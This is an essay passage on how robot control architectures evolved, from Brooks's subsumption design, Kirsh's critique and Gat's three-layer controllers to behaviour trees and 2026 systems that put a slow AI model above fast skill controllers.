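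Flatworms, unlike jellyfish, have a left and a right side and move front end first. Koopowitz and Keenan, whose experiments Prescott reviews, argued that the first brains evolved to stop the two sides from doing contradictory things. A rival explanation is that brains formed at the front of the body because the sense organs had gathered there. Koopowitz and Keenan replied that some flatworms have a brain but no marked concentration of sense organs at the front.

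The flatworm's brain is central, but it can recover from severe damage. When researchers removed half of it and let the nerves regrow, the remaining half regained suitable connections with the body. A brain transplanted into another flatworm took over many of its old functions. Control returned even when researchers put the brain back upside down or rotated it 180 degrees. The nerves took time to regrow, and the animals couldn't do without the brain in the meantime. But the brain's function, unlike Allen's, didn't depend on each connection staying exactly where it was.

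For larger brains, Prescott relies on the wiring argument. As a brain grows, it can't keep the same proportion of its cells connected, so mutual inhibition between distant parts requires too much wiring. All jawed vertebrates have basal ganglia or something equivalent, and Grillner, Robertson and Stephenson-Jones found in *The evolutionary origin of the vertebrate basal ganglia* (2013) that their structure and function have changed little over some 560 million years. This is good evidence that the arrangement is useful, but weaker evidence that it was necessary, since evolution may also keep a workable design because many other parts have come to depend on it.

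The wiring argument matters much less when modules are few or close together, and vertebrates use distributed selection in such cases. For example, two groups of cells that inhibit each other switch the mammalian brain between sleep and waking. Redgrave and colleagues also accept that selection within many of the brain's subsystems may have no identifiable switch. They propose a central selector for the animal's overall behaviour, where distant systems compete for the same muscles.

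Fish also have a pair of giant nerve cells, the Mauthner cells, that very quickly signal the muscles that bend the body away from a predator. In one account Prescott reviews, these cells mainly suppress whatever else the fish was doing, so that no conflicting command interferes with the escape. If researchers remove them, other cells still produce an escape that is only slightly weaker or slower.

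## Why the designs were hard to extend, and what replaced them

An engineer who adds a module to a working robot needs to know how it will affect the modules already there. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, written around 1990, Brooks admitted that nobody had a tool for predicting the conflicts and other surprises that would arise when a designer combined behaviours. This was true of subsumption, Maes's network and his own hormone system. He also admitted that nobody knew how well these designs would scale, and that no theorem showed they could do everything people might want from a robot, even in principle.

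The second problem grows quickly with the number of modules. The 15 behaviours in Herbert's arm form 105 pairs, and 40 behaviours would form 780. The two behaviours in most pairs probably never interfere, but the designer has to find the pairs that do, usually by running the robot. Brooks learned this way that a reflex for easing the load on Genghis's legs could make the whole robot sag.

Brooks proposed a way to analyse a single behaviour. An engineer could define wall-following as keeping three sonar readings within set ranges, rather than as staying a certain distance from a wall. The engineer would then try to prove that, in every situation that could have produced the current readings, the robot's next movement would keep the readings in range. Brooks had no comparable method for several behaviours running at once.

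### Changes that spread through the layers

Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone ran into these problems when they built a flight controller with the subsumption architecture. In a 1991 paper that Gat quotes, they traced most of their difficulties to a lack of modularity. A higher layer interferes with signals inside the lower ones, so designers can't design it independently, and the layers become more and more complex. A small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle could force them to redesign the whole controller.

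In Allen, a change to one layer can affect the layers above it. The Avoid module in layer 1 takes the repulsive force of obstacles directly from a module inside layer 0. If an engineer switches the force rule back to Brooks's 1985 version, obstacles more than a metre away exert less force, so Avoid steers around them less. Layer 2's goal headings also pass through Avoid, and their strength may now be wrong. Brooks's rule against altering a finished layer prevents this only while the robot's body and sensors stay the same.

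Hartley and Pipitone also found it sometimes artificial to rank one behaviour above another, and sometimes the lower one should take priority. Allen already contained such a case, since no upper layer could block Collide's halt signal. Brooks could wire in that exception, but a designer can't work out from the idea of layers alone when an exception is needed.

This was one team's experience with one controller, and other designers might have divided the task better. But the team's complaint was about the wiring, and it would apply to any robot whose upper layers depend on signals inside the lower ones.

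### Brooks and Kirsh on concepts

Hartley and Pipitone criticised subsumption as an engineering method. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, questioned whether it could ever produce most human abilities. He was answering Brooks's "Intelligence without Representation", which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed directly before his paper.

Brooks argued partly from evolution that moving around and reacting to the world must be the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning and language are fairly simple once a creature can do that. He noted that insects appeared about 450 million years ago, whereas people have been writing for only about 5,000 years. He also cited his robots, which got around real rooms without symbolic descriptions of them. The evolutionary argument is weak, since an ability may appear late because it is hard to evolve.

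Kirsh reconstructs the theory behind Brooks's robots as five claims:

1. Behaviour divides into separate activities, such as walking or collecting cans, each with its own sensing and control.
2. Engineers can build a complex creature by making simple activities reliable and then adding harder ones.
3. The world offers so much information that almost no activity requires a stored model of it.
4. Each activity needs only a small part of that information, which well-designed sensing can pick out.
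5. The hardest problem is coordination, and the state of the world plus a fixed order of preference can settle which activity runs.

If these claims hold, a robot can replace knowledge about the world with good control. Kirsh says this raises the question of whether 97 percent of human activity needs no concepts. Having a concept, in this sense, means being able to recognise a property that different things share and to consider whether other things might have it too. Someone with the concept "red" can think of a red apple or red paint even when neither is in sight.

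Kirsh accepts that a great deal of activity works as Brooks says. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle can find out whether a piece fits by looking and trying, and a correct placement never spoils a later one, so there is no need to think ahead. The method stops working when the surroundings don't contain enough information to settle the choice. Kirsh lists five kinds of task where this happens:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
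- preparing for events that are out of sight or still in the future
- using knowledge that isn't tied to one's own viewpoint, such as a recipe or a piece of advice
- solving problems, such as making room in a refrigerator for a new pot
- creative activities, including much of language

Making tea involves both sorts of activity. An agent can pour and stir using sensing alone, but the number of cups it needs depends on how many people are in the other room, and how it should stack the tray depends on the route to them.

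Skills built into Brooks's robots would also be hard to transfer to new objects. A controller that finds a soda can by a streak of red and a shiny curved surface can't use those features to find a coffee cup. The engineer can add another layer for cups, then another for the next object. A more general description of shape would capture what cans and cups have in common.

Another of Kirsh's objections applies to drive models. If wants work like capacitors that charge and discharge, the agent acts on the fullest one. But a person may turn down breakfast in exchange for a five-course lunch voucher, weighing current hunger against taste, comfort and diet. Kirsh thinks an agent with many such desires has to reason about them. The voting systems described earlier could weigh several preferences without concepts, so his objection is strongest when the better option is out of sight and the agent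 has to think of it before weighing it.

Brooks gave a partial answer on memory when he described Maja Mataric's robot, which built maps as it wandered indoors. The maps recorded patterns of sonar readings that recurred whenever the robot passed the same place, even by a somewhat different path, but contained no symbols for walls or doors. A robot can therefore remember places beyond its sensors' range without having concepts in Kirsh's sense. It is much harder to see how such a map could help a robot follow a recipe.

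Chalfant (1994) tried to give subsumption some ability to plan ahead while keeping its modules. In *Planning in Subsumption Architectures*, each behaviour also has a predictor, which responds to the same sensor readings and estimates the effects of acting on them. The predictors write predicted readings to a shared workspace, where the robot can compare plans before it moves. Each predictor contains only the part of a world model that its own behaviour needs. This would help with some of Kirsh's second group of tasks, but the modules can predict only what they could also sense.

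Kirsh's list is a good guide to what Brooks's robots couldn't do, but it is based on examples rather than experiments and doesn't prove that every task on it requires concepts. Kirsh also allowed that machines could have concepts without storing anything that looks like a symbol, which matters for the neural networks that control robots today.

### Reliable robots with one job

Some robot builders kept the layers but changed how the layers communicated. Gat describes Tooth, a robot 30 centimetres long that was finished in the summer of 1989. It had two small processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. Tooth searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb used as a beacon. Rocky III did a similar job outdoors a year later. Both ran dozens of trials without failing. Herbert was unreliable, though its task was more ambitious.

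In these two robots, a higher layer sent a lower one input or advice instead of replacing its results. The lower layer could carry out the advice in its own way, and the designer of the higher layer needed to understand only what kind of advice the lower layer accepted. This addresses Hartley and Pipitone's main complaint. Allen had one somewhat similar connection, in which Pathplan gave Avoid a heading and Avoid adjusted it for obstacles.

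But people could not give Tooth or Rocky III a different task without rewriting its control program, so neither robot was what Gat calls "taskable". To make Tooth take every second cup to a different place, a programmer would have to change the code. Shakey's users could type in a new goal, but the faster robots had no planner and so lacked that ability.

### Three layers, divided by what they remember

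Around 1990, three groups independently arrived at much the same solution to this problem. One of them was led by Connell, who had built Herbert and kept subsumption as part of the new design. Gat worked on another. Their controllers all had three parts, which ran at the same time:

- The controller contains simple behaviours, such as following a wall, that link sensors to motors. It responds fast and stores almost nothing.
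- The sequencer chooses which behaviour should run and with what settings. It remembers what has happened so far, but doesn't search through possible futures.
- The deliberator does the slow work, such as planning a route. The robot may change behaviour several times before it has an answer.

Gat explains this division by the kind of information each part stores. In the three-layer design, the sequencer stores memories of the past and the deliberator stores predictions about the future. An outdated plan therefore can't stop the controller from responding to what its sensors detect now.

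Gat's example is Alfred, a cylindrical robot with twelve sonars that competed in a 1993 contest. In one event it had to deliver coffee in a maze. It had a map but no information about where on the map it was starting. The job went as follows:

1. The sequencer switched on a behaviour that turned the robot toward the nearest object and drove up to it.
2. To check that the object was a wall and not a box, the robot followed it for 2 metres.
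3. It continued along the wall while the sequencer recorded each turn.
4. After each turn, the deliberator compared the record with the map. Once only one place matched, Alfred's position was known.
5. The robot searched the possible locations of the coffeepot in order. It couldn't detect a coffeepot, so people told it when it was close.
6. The deliberator planned a route to the delivery point, and the robot drove there.

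When a sonar pulse glanced off a wall, the reading suddenly became much longer. A simple controller would have turned toward the apparent gap and hit the wall. Alfred's controller rejected such readings and returned to the heading it had at the last good one. If Alfred travelled 2 metres without another good reading, it stopped. It therefore relied on its memory of the wall only long enough to get past a few bad echoes.

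Alfred also left some choices to the layer above. The controller turned away from an obstacle on either side, but when one was directly ahead, it had no basis for choosing a direction and didn't turn. The sequencer then swung the robot from side to side, in wider and wider turns, until it could move forward. Allen had no similar mechanism for an obstacle exactly in line with its goal.

Alfred was the only robot to complete the coffee event, and it came second in an event that involved escaping from a furnished office. One person had written all the contest code in three days. The wall behaviours and obstacle avoidance took fewer than 200 lines, and the planning was a plain exhaustive search. According to Gat, the main advantage of the design is that a good sequencer lets a robot do complex tasks with a very simple planner. The contest shows that a robot could regain some of Shakey's flexibility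 without stopping to plan before every move. However, one contest can't show that three layers work better than other designs, and nobody ran a different controller on Alfred.

The drawback was a return to central control. The sequencer is a central selector, the deliberator is a planner, and Alfred's map is a small world model. The controller kept the most useful part of subsumption, a fast connection between sensing and action that continues while slower parts work. Gat based the division on experience with robots rather than on a theory, so the design provided no general answer to Brooks's question about scaling.

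### Priorities that a designer can read

Brooks reports the common criticism that subsumption's programming language had no explicit priorities. An engineer had to trace the wires to find out which module would take precedence in a conflict. Behaviour trees and Bryson's behaviour-oriented design both solve this by specifying the priorities in one place.

Many researchers had insisted that every behaviour must always stay active. Bryson explains that the behaviours in their designs also do the sensing, so an inactive one could miss something important. Some rejected any hierarchy because they expected it to create bottlenecks. Bryson's method, which grew out of the Edmund design, avoids the risk of missing something by separating the behaviours from the choice between them. Each behaviour is a piece of software with its own sensing, memory and actions. A separate script contains the ranked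 drives and their triggers, as in Edmund. A behaviour can thus keep its memory up to date while the script checks only the few actions that matter for the current drive.

To add a goal, the designer adds a drive to the script, and writes a new behaviour only if the existing ones lack a necessary action. The designer can also store facts about the past in a behaviour's memory, so the agent can act differently in two situations that look the same to its sensors. Hartley and Pipitone had found this hard to arrange when modules communicated only through the world.

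A behaviour tree, a method that came to robotics from video games, arranges actions in a branching structure. Many times a second, a signal called a tick starts at the root and passes down the branches. Each action that receives it answers "success", "failure" or "running". Two kinds of branching point do most of the work:

- A Fallback tries its branches from left to right and stops at the first one that doesn't fail.
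- A Sequence also goes from left to right, but stops at the first one that doesn't succeed.

Suppose a robot that collects cans has a Fallback at the root with three branches. The first recharges the battery, and fails unless the battery is low. The second is a Sequence of finding a can, grasping it and carrying it home. The third makes the robot wander. With a full battery and a can in reach, the first branch fails and the tick moves on to the second, where the grasp action is running. If the grasp fails, the Sequence fails and the robot wanders. If the battery runs low instead, the first branch starts running on the next tick and interrupts the grasp.

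According to *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (Ögren and Sprague, 2022), this structure lets engineers develop, debug and extend one module without knowing the entire system in detail. However complicated a branch is inside, it returns only one of three results to its parent, so an engineer could replace the grasping action with a tree of twenty actions and leave the root unchanged.

*Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, by Michele Colledanchise and Petter Ögren, proves that behaviour trees generalise the subsumption architecture, along with decision trees and two other designs. In the proof for subsumption, all the controllers sit under a single Fallback, with the highest priority on the left. Each controller returns "running" when it needs control and "failure" when it doesn't. The Fallback stops at the first controller that needs control, which is the one subsumption would choose.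 A behaviour tree can therefore reproduce any such ranking, and can also contain Sequences, which a plain ranking lacks.

The theorem covers only the book's definition of subsumption, a simple ranking that leaves out Allen's timed suppression and substitution of single inputs. An engineer could probably reproduce both by writing them into the actions of a tree, but the simple construction in the proof doesn't.

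Behaviour trees also solve only part of Brooks's second problem. They show which branch has priority, but the designer still has to choose the order. Two branches can also undo each other's work, for instance if one opens a door to let the robot pass and another closes it to keep a room warm. A Fallback selects a single branch, so a tree finds a compromise candidate only if the designer writes an action that combines several concerns.

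### Slow models above fast controllers

Layered control is still common in robotics in 2026, but the upper layer is now often a large neural network. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a roadmap from the group Grid Robotics, describes the usual division into three layers. "System 2" is a general-purpose AI model, with supporting software, that interprets a request and chooses the next step. "System 1" is a set of skills such as grasping. Many of these skills are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. "System 0" keeps the robot balanced and drives its joints.

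The three run at very different speeds. System 0 typically updates 50 to 1,000 times a second, and skills in commercial systems reportedly update about 5 to 200 times a second. A leading AI model may take from a few seconds to tens of seconds to make one decision. If a skill sends 200 commands a second and the model takes ten seconds to return a decision, the robot carries out 2,000 commands in the meantime.

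The table compares this design with two of the older robots.

| | Allen | Alfred | Slow and fast models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the upper layer sends down | Substitute signals and blocks | A choice of behaviour, with settings | Usually a subtask in words, a set of waypoints or a list of numbers |
| What the robot stores about the world | The latest sonar map and its progress toward one goal | A maze map and a record of its movements | Objects, users' preferences and the state of its own body |
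| How it gets a new task | An engineer adds or rewires modules | An engineer writes a new sequence | A person asks for it |
| What works without the upper layer | Wandering and avoiding obstacles | Safety rules and the behaviour already selected | Balance, protective stops and the skill already running |

Present-day robots and subsumption share the principle that fast reactions must not wait for slow ones. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes a separate monitor that watches for events such as a person entering the robot's workspace. The monitor can make System 0 slow down or stop under fixed safety rules, without waiting for the AI model. Allen's Collide module did a similar job. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports a result that supports separating fast control from slow reasoning. HiRT used a slow vision-language model to guide a fast controller, which doubled the control rate. Success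 on tasks with moving objects rose from 48 to 75 percent, while success with stationary objects stayed about the same.

Most of the rest is closer to Alfred, or even to Shakey. The upper layer plans, chooses the skill and keeps records of the world, all of which Brooks had tried to avoid. The lower layer is also less independent. Allen could wander before Brooks had built a layer that chose destinations. In *τ₀-VLA* (2026), by contrast, the upper model generates the subtask, and the lower model determines only how to carry it out at each step.

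The upper model also supplies the general knowledge that Kirsh thought robots would need. Nobody has to write a new layer for coffee cups if the model can recognise a cup and choose a suitable grasp. People can also give advice or change their minds. In an example from *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, a robot is grasping a red cup when the user asks for the blue one. The monitor interrupts the AI model, which cancels the grasp. The robot must confirm that its arm has stopped before it reaches for the blue cup.

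Suppose the skill then reports success, but the wrist camera shows the blue cup still on the shelf. The model compares the report with the image, views the cup from another angle and tries a different grasp. Herbert's arm controller made no such comparison. The roadmap's proposed design includes this kind of check after every action, but existing systems have only some parts of that design.

#### When the layers misunderstand each other

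Sending advice downward helps only if the lower layer follows it. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) reports a robot whose upper model sent waypoints to a lower one that also received camera images and a verbal instruction. Because of these other inputs, the waypoints had almost no influence on the robot's movements. Hartley and Pipitone had the opposite problem, with upper layers that interfered too much with the lower ones.

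The lower layer may also lack a concept that the upper one has. In an example from *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), an upper model repeatedly sent the command "grasp the screw", but the lower model didn't recognise the screw and picked up other objects. The upper model could command it to drop them, but repeating "grasp the screw" didn't help. The researchers therefore trained lower models to accept several kinds of command, so that the upper one could switch to a command such as "move up and left".

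Some systems avoid the gap by using fewer layers. π₀.₅, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, uses a single network that first writes a subtask and then produces the movements for it. General-purpose models can now also control robots without trained skills. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes 2026 evaluations in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 sent low-level commands directly to robots. In some of these tests, the models had no training for the specific robot tasks. An early evaluation found that GPT-6 Astra beat trained robot controllers on many benchmarks. Handling objects was still one of these models' weaker abilities.

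Speed remains a reason to keep a fast layer underneath. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a memory test in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 92.1 percent of 800 simulated episodes. The simulator paused during each call, which took 18.3 seconds on average, but a real kitchen could keep changing while the model computed its answer.

The two layers can also be hard to tell apart from outside. In Figure AI's Helix and NVIDIA's GR00T N1, the upper network sends the lower one a list of numbers that people can't read as a command. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* therefore attributes high-level decisions to the upper network only if an experiment that replaces it shows that it makes them. An engineer could trace Allen's wires to find out which module would override the others, but with Helix the engineer has to swap a part and watch what the robot does.
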